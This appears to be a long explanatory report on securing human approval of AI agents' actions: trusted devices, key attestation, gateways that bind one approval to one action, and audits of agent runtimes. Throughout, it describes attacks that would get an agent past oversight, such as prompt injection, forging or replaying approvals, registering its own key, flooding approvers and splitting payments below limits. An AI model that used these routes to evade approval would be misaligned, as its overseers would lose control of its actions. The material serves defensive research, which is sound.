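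Accurate details of one action may still leave out what makes it harmful. Suppose the owner has told her agent never to send her customer list outside the business. The agent asks to copy the list into a file named "print order", and later to email that file to the printing firm. She allows both. Each request is accurate, but the second sends the customer list outside the business. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases like this, and notes that a complete log would reveal the problem only to a reviewer willing to piece the steps together.

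Its proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, tracks where data came from and organises the approval request around the consequence of the pending action. In the example, the owner would read that the email will send her customer list to an outside firm, against her earlier instruction. When the researchers used the ledger's monitor to block actions, far fewer unsafe effects went through. This is evidence that software can recognise such sequences, but the test did not involve showing a person the consequence and leaving the decision to her.

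## What must lie outside the agent's reach?

An accurate screen doesn't help the shop owner if the agent can press the button for her, or if it has registered its own key with the bank in place of hers. Breckenridge and colleagues tried to identify everything in an approval step that an agent must be unable to read or forge. They began with experiments in which agents built on many recent models got past existing approval steps after reading planted instructions. Their answer is two conditions for a trusted entity, a device or place outside the agent's control that connects the person with the service. They call an approval step that meets their definition an inalienable human in the loop, or I-HITL, because the agent cannot remove the human from it.

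### A compromised computer in the middle

The theory comes from research on online banking and internet voting. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, studied how a person can communicate safely with a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls. They draw each arrangement as a topology, a diagram with the parties as points and the channels between them as arrows. The person in their model can remember any number of messages, compare them and make up random values, but she can't encrypt or sign anything without help. She may also have a trusted device.

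That device can be a sheet of paper. In code voting, the election authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate's name. The voter types only her candidate's code into her computer. The computer has no record of the other codes or of which candidate her code stands for, so it can block her vote but can't read or change it.

A code sheet covers only the choices printed on it, and no sheet could list every payment a business might make. For open-ended messages, Basin and colleagues describe a device with a small screen and a secret key that it shares with the server. The shop owner would type her payment into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device shows her the payment and a code computed from the payment and the key. If the payment is still the one she typed, she copies the code into the computer, and the bank checks it. If the computer had changed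 100 euros to 1,000, she would see 1,000 on the device's screen. The computer can still read everything, but preventing alteration matters more for an approval than keeping it secret.

Basin and colleagues worked out exactly which topologies let a person send a server any message she chooses without the computer altering it. The topology must have a route from her to the server, a direct link between her and the device, and at least one link into the device and one out of it. She may only need to read from the device, not type into it.

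They assumed that the device's links to the person and the server are fully secure, and that the device can share a key with the server from the start. They suggested that later work study weaker links. Breckenridge and colleagues do this and also drop the assumption of a shared key. For agents, dropping that assumption matters at least as much as allowing weaker links, since the agent may already be running when the owner sets up her device.

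### Four kinds of channel

Both models grade a channel by what the attacker, here the agent, can do to messages on it:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can it insert false ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

A locked, glass-fronted noticeboard is an authentic channel, because anyone can read the notices but only the keyholder can post one. A letterbox is a confidential channel, because anyone can put a letter in but only the householder can read it. In I-HITL, the agent can delay or block messages on all four kinds of channel, so no protocol can guarantee that an approval arrives.

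The parties are the human, the platform, the service and, in some topologies, the trusted entity. For the invoice, these are the shop owner, her computer, the bank and perhaps a phone or a hardware wallet. The trusted entity could also be a bank branch that she visits in person.

### Completeness and approval-binding

An I-HITL protocol has three parts. After enrolment, the bank has a verification key $vk$. After a message $m$, such as "pay the printing firm 100 euros", is approved, the bank also has a proof $\pi$. The bank then runs $\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \pi)$, which returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

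The protocol is complete if the check gives 1 whenever everyone follows the procedure, nobody interferes, and the owner agrees to $m$. Without this requirement, a bank that refused every payment would count as secure.

It is approval-binding if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the owner saw a request for } m \text{ and approved it}$$

for every message and proof that the agent can produce. The agent may start as many approvals as it likes and interleave them, and the guarantee must hold whatever else the owner agrees to. It must also hold if the agent was active during enrolment. This covers the two conditions that Kodathala and colleagues set for an approval, except that the definition takes for granted that the service executes the message it verified.

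### Why the platform alone cannot carry an approval

In the simplest topology, the owner can reach the bank only through the computer that the agent controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol in this topology is both complete and approval-binding.

In the proof, the agent impersonates the owner. It runs the procedure an honest owner would follow, which isn't secret, as a program. It passes the bank's requests to this simulated owner, has the simulated owner agree, and sends the replies to the bank. The bank receives exactly what a real owner who agreed would have sent. A complete protocol has to accept those messages, but the real owner never saw a request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

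The result would hold even if people could do cryptography in their heads. A better cipher wouldn't help, because the agent has every secret and channel that the owner has.

The model assumes that people start with no secrets, but in practice they have some, such as PINs and passwords. Basin and colleagues show that if a person and a server share two secrets, $x$ and $y$, that the computer doesn't know, she can send $x$ to mean $y$ by any route between them. But she can use $x$ only once, because typing it reveals it to the computer. A password that she types for every payment is no longer secret from the agent after the first. Basin and colleagues consider such schemes of little practical interest, since people would normally read their single-use secrets from a code sheet, which is a trusted device.

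The theorem covers many real designs. Breckenridge and colleagues place many published and commercial approval steps in this topology, including those where the owner sees and answers the request in the agent's own software.

### The two conditions

Adding a trusted entity helps only if its channels are good enough. Write $H$ for the human, $S$ for the service and $T$ for the trusted entity, and let $\ell_{TH}$ be the kind of channel from $T$ to $H$, with the other pairs labelled in the same way. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if

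$$\ell_{TH} \in \{\text{confidential, secure}\} \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_{HT} \in \{\text{authentic, secure}\}$$

and

$$\ell_{ST} \in \{\text{confidential, secure}\} \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_{TS} \in \{\text{authentic, secure}\}.$$

The first condition is that the device must be able to show the owner something the agent can't read, or receive something from her that the agent can't forge. The second is that the same must hold between the device and the bank. Each connection needs this protection in only one direction, and everything else can pass through the agent's computer.

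Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, the agent can impersonate the owner, because it can read whatever the device shows her and forge her reply. If the second fails, it can impersonate the device, and the bank registers a key that the agent generated. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are also sufficient by constructing two ways to enrol and two ways to approve, and showing that either enrolment works with either approval.

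The trusted entity doesn't have to be a second device. Kodathala and colleagues found in experiments that a second device added nothing measurable over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The two results are compatible, because a confirmation that the agent can't reach is itself a trusted entity. Keeping it out of reach is difficult. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-protected agent logins that nobody has fully built yet, acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The design instead uses a software check, which an attacker with administrator rights could defeat.

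### One enrolment and one approval

Suppose the shop owner has a device whose screen the agent can't read, and which can send the bank messages the agent can't forge. To enrol, the device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the bank, which stores it as $vk$. The agent could block this message, but it couldn't substitute its own key.

When the invoice arrives, the approval has five steps:

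1. The bank sends "100 euros to the printing firm" to the device by way of the owner's computer.
2. The device picks a fresh code, records it beside the payment, and shows both to the owner.
3. If she agrees, she enters the payment and the code on her computer, which forwards them to the device.
4. The device compares them with its record and, if they match, signs the payment.
5. The signature travels through the computer to the bank, which verifies it with $vk$ and pays.

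The agent handles almost every message here but can do little with them. If it changes the amount to 1,000 euros on the way to the device, the owner reads 1,000 euros and refuses. If it shows her a fake request, it has to invent the code, and the device has no record of that code. The proof assumes that fresh codes are impossible to guess, but a six-digit code has only a million possible values, so a real device would have to limit attempts.

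The owner can instead approve without a code by sending the payment details to the device through an input that the agent can't forge. The device then signs what it receives. In the alternative enrolment, the protected channel runs in the opposite direction, from the bank to the device. The bank sends a temporary secret key that the agent can't read, and the device uses it to sign the public key it is registering.

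### Screens, buttons and keypads

The first condition depends on how the owner reads requests on the device and how she answers them. A display is trusted if the agent can't fake a request on it, and private if the agent can't read it. A phone's screen may be trusted without being private, since accessibility software can read other apps' windows. An input is trusted if the agent can't imitate it in software. A hardware wallet's buttons and a phone's fingerprint sensor qualify, but taps on an ordinary phone screen don't.

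It also matters how much an input can express. A keypad can carry any message, whereas a button or fingerprint check carries only a yes. The combinations that meet the first condition are:

| Display | Untrusted input | Trusted button | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trusted nor private | No | No | Yes |
| Private only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted and private | Yes | Yes | Yes |

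A trusted keypad works even when every screen shows false information, because the owner types the payee and the amount herself. A button needs a trusted or private display. If the display is trusted but not private and the agent can imitate the input, the owner sees the correct payment, but the agent can forge her approval. A private display supports approval by code, as in the five steps above, so it works with any input.

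### How the bank knows whose key it has

The second condition depends on the device's key. The bank receives a public key over the internet and has to work out whether the matching private key is inside the owner's device or on the agent's computer. It can rely on key attestation, a signed statement that a particular kind of device generated the key and protects it in a particular way.

On an Android phone, the statement comes with a chain of certificates, each used to verify the next. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, if the chain begins with Google's root key and Google has revoked none of the certificates, the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure. Google tells developers to check the chain on a separate server, because a compromised phone might accept a false one. Ledger's wallets use a similar chain. Each wallet generates a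 key pair in the factory, Ledger signs the public half, and the wallet uses the private half to certify further keys for attestation. Apps on the wallet can't read those keys. Each signature also depends on a digest of the app that requested it, so the bank can tell which app that was.

Without attestation, Breckenridge and colleagues treat the device's connection with the bank as insecure, even if the key is safe, because they grade devices by what the service can verify. This standard is strict, but a bank that can't verify where a key came from can't rule out that the agent supplied it.

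Attestation can also show whether the key is extractable, meaning that the owner can copy it out of the device. Some wallets allow this so that people can recover their money if the device breaks. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key encumbered if its owner can't let anything else act as the device. *Liquefaction* (2024), a paper on cryptocurrency keys, describes encumbrance as giving a program, instead of a person, control over a key. In one of its examples, a briber rents somebody's voting key, which is worthwhile only if the owner can't use the key during the rental to override the vote. In I-HITL, the same property assures the bank that the agent doesn't have the owner's key, because she can't give it away.

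A well-protected key is not enough. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies agents that sign software and documents with keys stored in special hardware. The hardware stops the agent from copying a key, but once a signing session is open, it can't distinguish a request the owner wants from one that began as planted text. Such hardware can satisfy the bank's condition while failing the owner's. Sambrook and Sovio therefore have the system request a person's approval unless someone has already fixed the content to be signed.

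### Weak and strong forms

An owner might help the agent approve actions in her place, to save effort or to blame the agent later. A device provides weak I-HITL if it meets both conditions only when the owner uses it as intended, and strong I-HITL if it meets them whatever she does with it.

With the weak form, an owner can give the agent the means to approve payments, and the bank can't tell the agent's approvals from hers. With the strong form, she can still approve a harmful payment, but she can't plausibly claim that the agent approved it. The difference would matter to a regulator or employer who requires a human to make the decision but doesn't fully trust that person to do so.

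The bank needs attestation for either form, but only the strong form requires an encumbered key. If the owner can turn off the fingerprint check for individual approvals, the device's input no longer counts as trusted in the strong sense.

Strong I-HITL is aimed at owners who help the agent by handing over their key or some other lasting means of approval. In terrorist fraud, the prover instead helps by answering each challenge live, and she keeps her key. Under the model, an owner who is shown every request and actively agrees to each one has approved them, even if she agrees only because the agent told her to.

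### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to a selection of devices and apps. Countersign in the table is their own prototype.

| Trusted entity | Owner's condition | Bank's condition | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Met | Met | Strong |
| Ledger wallet running Countersign | Met | Met | Strong |
| Phone running Countersign | Met | Met | Strong |
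| Handheld card reader with a bank card | Met | Met if the owner is honest | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | Not met | Met | Neither |
| World's app | Not met | Met | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Met in the best configuration | Not met | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Not met | Not met | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | Not met | Not met | Neither |

The security key ranks near the bottom, despite protecting well against phishing, because it has no screen and so fails the owner's condition. It meets the bank's condition, since its private key never leaves the hardware and its manufacturer can vouch for it. The Talisman is a similar token with a screen. The service puts the action into the passkey challenge, the token displays the action, and the owner enters her PIN on the token before it signs.

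Push-approval apps, which send a yes-or-no question to a phone, have the opposite problem. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile and assumed, in its favor, that it ties the owner's fingerprint to the text on the screen. Even then, the service receives no evidence that the registered key belongs to the owner's phone. Duo appears to have begun using attestation on Android, but it doesn't document this. A service that trusts Duo to check the phone, show the right text and report the answer honestly could get strong I-HITL on Android, but it would have no proof to verify for itself or show to anyone else.

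Emailed and texted codes fail in three ways. An agent with access to the inbox can read the code, the owner types it into a computer that the agent controls, and the code involves no device key that anyone could attest. Authenticator apps compute their codes on the phone, but the service usually delivers the secret used to compute them through the computer during set-up, so the agent may be able to read it.

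The handheld reader is an older and simpler device. The owner inserts her bank card, enters her PIN and the payment details on the reader, and copies the resulting code to her computer. The bank wrote the key into the card and delivered it without involving her computer, so no attestation is needed. The reader provides only the weak form because the card performs every step that uses the secret key, and she could lend the card and PIN to someone or something else.

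The designers of one of the entries made this classification, which covers a selection of products. For the closed apps, they relied on documentation and stated assumptions. Their reasons are specific enough for vendors to contest, and a draft change to World's specification already responds to one of them. Under that change, the app's hardware key would sign whether a biometric check took place. Breckenridge and colleagues say this would give the app strong I-HITL for actions that a service has registered in advance.

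### Countersign

Countersign shows that ordinary phones can meet both conditions. It has versions for Android, iPhones and Ledger wallets, and Breckenridge and colleagues tested all three on real devices. Each app needs only about 150 lines of core code and the service about 1,000, because most of the security comes from functions that the devices already have.

On Android, the phone's secure hardware generates a key that works only after a fingerprint or similar check. It also produces an attestation of this restriction, which the bank verifies at enrolment. Google supplies a signed verdict that the phone is running an unmodified system and the genuine Countersign app, and the bank requests a new one with every approval.

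When the invoice needs approval, the app shows the payment and blocks other apps from drawing over it. The owner scans her fingerprint, and the key signs exactly the text the app displayed. If an agent on her computer asks to pay a criminal, the most it can do is make that request appear on her phone.

The phone version still depends on the phone's operating system to connect the fingerprint check with the words on the screen. Android Protected Confirmation would have removed this dependence. The Ledger version avoids it by running on a separate device where the agent can't run code. The device's screen is private as well as trusted, but the owner has to buy a wallet, and Ledger doesn't currently ship an app that does this.

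On iPhones, Breckenridge and colleagues claim the strong form only if nobody has removed the operating system's built-in restrictions. Apple's attestation identifies the genuine app but gives no evidence that the operating system is intact. It also can't certify that a key requires a face or fingerprint check, so the bank has to rely on the app's report of that.

Attestation also describes a device at one moment. If an attacker takes over an iPhone's operating system after enrolment, the original attestation remains valid. The fresh Android verdicts reduce this problem, but they can still miss a takeover that happened after the phone last started, because the phone measures its system when it boots.

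Every phone approval depends on Apple or Google. According to Google's documentation, Google usually revokes leaked attestation keys within several days of discovering the leak, but sometimes takes longer. Until then, a bank could accept a false attestation. Leaks affect only an older method that loaded the keys in the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only a newer method, so this risk should shrink as people replace their phones.

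Countersign has no backup for the signing key, because a backup would make the key extractable and reduce the system to the weak form. An owner who loses her phone must enrol a new one. The bank then has to establish that the new phone is hers, perhaps while an agent controls the computer she is using.

### What the model leaves out

The theorems don't settle that last question, because they involve one human and one device and assume the link between them. With many customers, the bank also has to know which person holds which device. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling from a session that the bank authenticated before the agent took control of the computer, or having the device collect biometric data that the service can compare. Even then, the owner could hand her enrolled device to an assistant, and only a biometric check at every approval would stop the assistant from using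 it.

They also leave out replay, noting that a service can add a nonce to each message if every execution needs its own approval. The service has to decide which actions require approval. If the bank lets the agent change a payee's account number without asking, even a perfect approval step for payments won't catch the change.

The model also does not cover what happens in the owner's mind. If she approves every request without reading it, or reads a request carefully but misunderstands it, the protocol has still worked as defined. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that strong I-HITL could produce evidence for laws that require human oversight, but concede that the evidence would show that the owner approved a request but not whether she paid attention to it.

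An agent can still choose which approvals get through, even if it can't forge them. Suppose the owner approves a transfer into her business account and then a payment out of it. Both are harmless in that order, but if the agent blocks the first and delivers the second, the account may be overdrawn. The guarantee against forgery applies to each message separately, so the service has to check whether a sequence makes sense.

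Finally, the model needs a service that the agent doesn't control. A bank is a natural example, but a coding agent may try to delete files on the computer it runs on. Protecting those files would require an isolated program on that computer to fill the bank's role. Breckenridge and colleagues regard the computers on which AI companies run their most capable models as the critical open case, because an agent there might be able to control the approval step meant to restrain it.

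## How can an approval be tied to one action and one use?

A bank can hold a payment until its customer approves it, but no bank is involved when an agent sends an email or works with a folder of files. A developer can fill that role with a gateway, a program on a separate computer that holds the passwords and keys the agent's tools need. When the agent requests an action, the gateway gets approval and then carries out the action itself. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an arrangement because an agent that holds a reusable key can keep misusing it after a single successful prompt injection.

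Suppose the shop owner's gateway holds her access to the bank, and her agent can reach the bank only through the gateway. If the agent had her banking password, it could bypass the gateway and act without her approval.

### One approval for one payment

When the agent asks to pay the 100-euro invoice, the approval takes five steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the tool call in a standard form and stores it under a new identifier.
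2. It computes the digest of the stored payment.
3. The owner's phone shows her the payment. If she agrees, the phone signs the digest together with the identifier and a nonce.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the approval as used.
5. It executes the payment it stored in step 1.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a standard form for JSON, a common text format made of named fields. Fixed rules for writing numbers and ordering the fields ensure that two computers holding the same data compute the same digest. The payment might become:

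```
{"amount":"100.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"printing firm","reference":"invoice 417"}
```

Yu and colleagues warn that an ambiguous standard form breaks the binding, however strong the digest procedure. If the form left out the currency, 100 euros and 100 dollars would have the same digest. The phone and the gateway might also interpret the same text differently, so the owner would approve one payment and the gateway would execute another. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore rejects any field it doesn't recognise and accepts only one amount and one currency per payment.

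Write $P$ for the payment in standard form, $id$ for the identifier, $n$ for the nonce and $k$ for the private key on the phone. In outline, the signature is

$$h = H(P), \qquad c = H(h,\ id,\ n), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(c).$$

The three values inside $c$ need labels too. If the gateway joined them end to end, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would look the same as identifier 123 with nonce 45. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by putting the values in named fields and using the same standard form.

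Checking the digest and executing the stored payment prevent the agent from substituting a different payment. If the agent returns with a request for 1,000 euros, the new digest doesn't match the one the owner's phone signed, and the gateway refuses the request. Marking the approval as used would not prevent this substitution, because the agent needs only one use to send the wrong amount.

The digest alone doesn't prevent reuse, because a second payment of 100 euros to the printing firm has the same digest as the one she approved. The identifier and nonce distinguish Monday's approval from Tuesday's, but the gateway must also record that it has used Monday's. It must check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive together could both pass the check. Yu and colleagues' design uses up the nonce even if a later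 check fails, so the agent can't keep trying variations with the same nonce.

The same conditions apply outside payments. *Loop Engineering* (2026) treats a person's approval of a software change as a receipt for one version of the code. If the code changes, the receipt becomes invalid, even if the change request keeps its name. A receipt for a test system also doesn't cover the live system. *Provable Authority* (2026) adds that approval cannot make up for missing authority. If the shop assistant has no right to make payments, her signature on the correct digest doesn't authorise a payment.

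### When the gateway can't store the action

A browser agent often acts by clicking a button on someone else's web page, and the page may change between the approval and the click. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) therefore have the browser compare the outgoing request with what the person approved, as the request leaves. If the payee or amount differs, the browser stops the request and asks the person again. The browser also writes the approval prompt from the pending action and displays it outside the web page, where the page can't alter it.

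They tested this on 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks with several language models. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials without an approval step, 72 per cent with an ordinary prompt based on the page's own labels, and none with the new request. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. However, the approver was a program that refused every request the browser had flagged as risky, so the tests show that the browser flagged or blocked these attacks, but not how often a person would act on the warning. Irshad and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the web page but not the browser, which gives the attacker much less power than control of the whole platform would.

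### One payment sent, or one payment made?

Even if each approval works only once, that limits only what the gateway sends. Suppose the gateway sends the request to pay the printing firm 100 euros, and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may or may not have paid. If the gateway treats the missing reply as a failure and the owner approves a second attempt, the firm may be paid twice, with a valid approval for each payment.

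*HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes a design, not yet implemented, that separates the approval from the sending. Before sending anything, the gateway permanently records that it has used the right to send. If it crashes after making that record but before sending, no payment leaves, but the gateway can't use the approval again. If a reply goes missing, the gateway records the outcome as unknown, holds back any action that might conflict, and looks for evidence, for example by asking the bank whether the payment exists. Majid accepts that some approved actions will remain unfinished so that the gateway doesn't repeat one whose outcome is uncertain.

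### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues turn their two conditions for an approval into seven testable properties, which they use to audit existing agent software and test their own design.

| Property | Requirement | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval | The agent can't press yes for the owner |
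| Effect binding | The signature covers the digest of the action that runs | Approval of 100 euros doesn't permit 1,000 |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and causes at most one execution | Monday's approval can't pay again on Tuesday |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software writes the request from the action, and different actions look different | The owner reads the real payee and amount |
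| Non-repudiation | A third party can verify what the device signed | An accountant can check the approval later |
| Scope integrity | A standing approval covers only what the owner left open, within signed limits | Permission to pay the printing firm doesn't extend to a new account |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't win approval through the number of its requests | The gateway stops asking after repeated refusals |

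"Effect" here means a description of the tool call that includes the tool, the kind of action, the values and every recipient. It doesn't cover everything the call will cause. For example, the description of a command to delete a folder doesn't list the folder's contents.

### The reference gateway

Their own design, ASU (Agent Step-Up), follows the five steps above. For each request, the gateway uses a written policy to decide whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the owner. If it has to ask, the agent receives only an identifier. The gateway sends the request directly to the phone, so the agent never handles the text the owner reads. The heading lists every recipient, and the agent's explanation appears in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

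The owner can tick "allow similar" to give a standing approval. The gateway, not the agent, then drafts the terms and includes their digest in what her phone signs. She can leave open the amount, up to a limit, and free text such as a memo, up to a set length, but never the recipient, account, file path or web address. The approval also has an expiry date, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. By default, the gateway prompts her again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, regardless of any standing approvals.

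The gateway also limits how often an agent can ask for approval. Each session can have at most one request waiting and make at most six calls a minute, and each person can have at most three requests waiting across all sessions. After three refusals, the gateway stops accepting requests from that agent. These checks add little delay. In tests on a laptop, the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a request and about as long to verify the answer.

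### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, the program that Radu and colleagues had used for their payment protocol. Their model covers any number of sessions. In it, the agent chooses every tool call and explanation, reads everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. They tested 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and every result matched their predictions, including the predicted failures.

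The main result is that the gateway executes an action under an approval only if the owner approved that action beforehand. This depends on three assumptions. The researchers removed each in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides from the trusted details, not the agent's explanation | She approves a payment she has misunderstood | Her signature covers the payment that runs |
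| Only the owner's device can register her first key | The agent registers its own key and approves its own requests | Each approval works only once |
| The page that requests the signature shows the payment being signed | She reads one payment and signs another | A third party can verify which digest her device signed |

The signers at Bybit were in the situation described in the last row. The second assumption concerns enrolment. Breckenridge and colleagues' definition covers an agent that is already active during enrolment, but ASU requires a one-time registration link that reaches the owner by a route the agent can't use. The proof assumes this route exists, so someone still has to provide it.

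The weaker designs confirm that substitution and reuse need separate defences. When the researchers removed the step that marks an approval as used, only single use failed. When they had the owner approve a session instead of a particular payment, single use held but binding failed. They also replaced the owner's signature with a code computed from a key she shares with the gateway. The other tested properties held, but the code could not serve as evidence for a third party, since the gateway could have produced it.

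These proofs apply to a model, not to the gateway's 5,600 lines of code. The model assumes that no two actions share a digest and that no two requests look alike. The researchers support the second assumption only with automated tests. The model also leaves out the free text in standing approvals, and it can't show whether anyone reads the request.

### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues ran their experiments with programs that imitate different kinds of approvers, rather than with real people. One program compares every detail of a request with what the task requires, which makes it more reliable than any real person. Another reads only the main fields and misses differences at rates the researchers assumed, such as a fifth of the time for a small change in an email address. Others imitate people who are careless, grow tired, or believe whatever the agent writes.

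In 27,108 scripted trials, a hostile agent attacked nine approval designs across 28 scenarios. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a record kept outside the agent showed that the action had happened. In four scenarios, the agent attacked binding, single use or the scope of a standing approval after the approver had agreed to something. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to an action, but none succeeded against ASU with the approver that reads only the main fields. This result mainly shows that the software works as designed, because the agent can't substitute a different action when the gateway executes only what it stored.

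The researchers measured the effect of the request's wording with AgentDojo, a public set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. They replayed 609 pairs, each made up of a normal task and a planted one. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted but requested something else.

When the approver read the agent's description, 54 per cent of the attacks succeeded (uncertainty range 42 to 65 per cent). When it read a request that the gateway wrote from the action, 3 per cent succeeded (0 to 11 per cent). All the attacks that still succeeded used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

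Those figures are for the approver that compares every detail. With the approver that believes the agent, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded whether the request used ASU or the agent's own description, because the ASU request still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 per cent. A designer who keeps the explanation for convenience therefore relies on the owner to discount it.

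Showing only the payee and the amount, the two details that European payment law requires, also let more attacks through. With truthful descriptions and the approver that sometimes misses differences, 20 per cent succeeded, compared with 6 per cent when the request showed everything. AgentDojo includes many emails, and the harmful part of an email may be in neither field.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

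Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so the researchers could test a kind of approver that companies use. They gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model judged every request three times, once from the agent's description alone, once from the gateway's version with the agent's explanation, and once from the gateway's version without it.

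| Approver's source | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Gateway's request, with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |

Every model did better with the gateway's version of a request than with the description. The worst model refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when judging from the description, but every model refused at least 90 per cent when judging from the gateway's version. In one test, all 15 models approved an action when the description left out part of it, and all 15 refused it when the gateway described it in full. The models failed mainly because the description lacked details they needed, not because they reasoned badly. One harmful and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the descriptions alone.

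Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports, and the gateway's version displayed it. The models gave the placeholder as their reason in 88 of the 103 such refusals examined more closely. Without those, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2 per cent. The placeholder can't explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would still have caught 92 per cent of them even if every refusal that mentioned it were counted as a miss.

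The models were almost unaffected by the agent's explanation once they could also read the trusted details, unlike the simulated approver that believes the agent. People may behave differently. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which tested people, showing the exact values reduced approvals of unsafe actions only from 55 to 43 per cent.

### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a trusted request on the agent's own computer, with no phone or signature, and found that the second device added nothing measurable. The two designs' results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons in the scripted trials and in every comparison on AgentDojo. The three differences arose because only ASU offered standing approvals. In the scenario that used them, standing approvals cut the error rate from 20 per cent to zero for the approver that misses some details,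 because the agent had fewer chances to mislead it. They raised the careless approver's rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one thoughtless tick authorised later actions too.

The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit from the phone, because the attacker never controlled the computer's display. The phone would matter if the agent took over the display as well. The phone also supplies a signature that an accountant or a court could check later.

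### Too many requests

ASU performed worst against flooding, in which an agent keeps asking for approval and needs the approver to make only one mistake. Without limits on requests, the approver that misses some details eventually approved a harmful one in every trial. The attack still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials when limits were in place.

A simple calculation shows why a limit helps so little. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts a fraction $p$ of harmful requests, independently each time, and the gateway locks the agent out after $k$ refusals. The chance that at least one request gets through is

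$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is one in five and $k$ is three, the chance that at least one harmful request is approved is about 49 per cent. With 30 attempts it would be 99.9 per cent, so the limit is worth having. But to bring the chance below 5 per cent with three attempts, the approver would have to wrongly approve fewer than 17 in every 1,000 harmful requests.

Login security has had the same problem. NIST advises services to limit how many push notifications they send a user between successful logins, because people may approve one just to stop the interruptions. It no longer accepts logins in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve. The user must instead transfer a code from one device to the other, which is harder to do absent-mindedly. The code must expire within ten minutes and work only once.

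An alternative is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the software asks about fewer actions than it could. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar result using their own assumptions about fatigue. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62 per cent when it asked about nothing, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions the gateway no longer asked about. The order of the three policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a designer can't use these numbers to decide where to set the threshold.

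An approval protects only the actions that the policy sends to the approver. In one scenario, the agent caused harm through a series of payments that were each too small to need approval. It succeeded every time against every design until the researchers turned on the limit on combined spending. That limit works because payments are easy to add up. There is no similar total to limit when a customer list leaves the business through several steps that each look harmless, and a digest of the last step is the same whether or not the earlier steps happened.

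## How do current agent products and standards carry an approval?

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway is a research prototype, but developers can already use the approval step that comes with an agent runtime, a software package that runs the model, calls the tools and can pause for a person's answer. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten runtimes. In half of the cases where they could measure binding, something other than the approver could change the action after the approval.

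### An audit of ten runtimes

The researchers ran nine of the ten runtimes and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. In the nine they ran, they replaced the language model with a simple stand-in so that the results would reflect the software and not a model's behavior. They also wrote test procedures for three proprietary coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor) but did not run them.

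The binding test examined who could still change an action after the run had paused. Edits by the approver, such as changing the amount before agreeing, didn't count as a flaw because the feature is meant to allow them. A runtime passed if the approved action couldn't be changed by anyone able to tell the paused run to continue, or by anyone able to write to the database where the run was saved. It passed partly if the action was safe only from the first group, and failed if the first group could change it.

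One runtime has no approval feature, and the researchers only read the code of another. Of the remaining eight cases, each from a different runtime, three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

| Runtime or feature | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Does an approval work only once? | Is there a limit on requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Partly | No |
| AutoGen's approval of code | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
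| Model Context Protocol's Python kit | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Google ADK | Partly | Partly | No |
| LangGraph | No | Partly | No |
| Agno | No | Partly | No |
| Pydantic AI | No | Partly | No |
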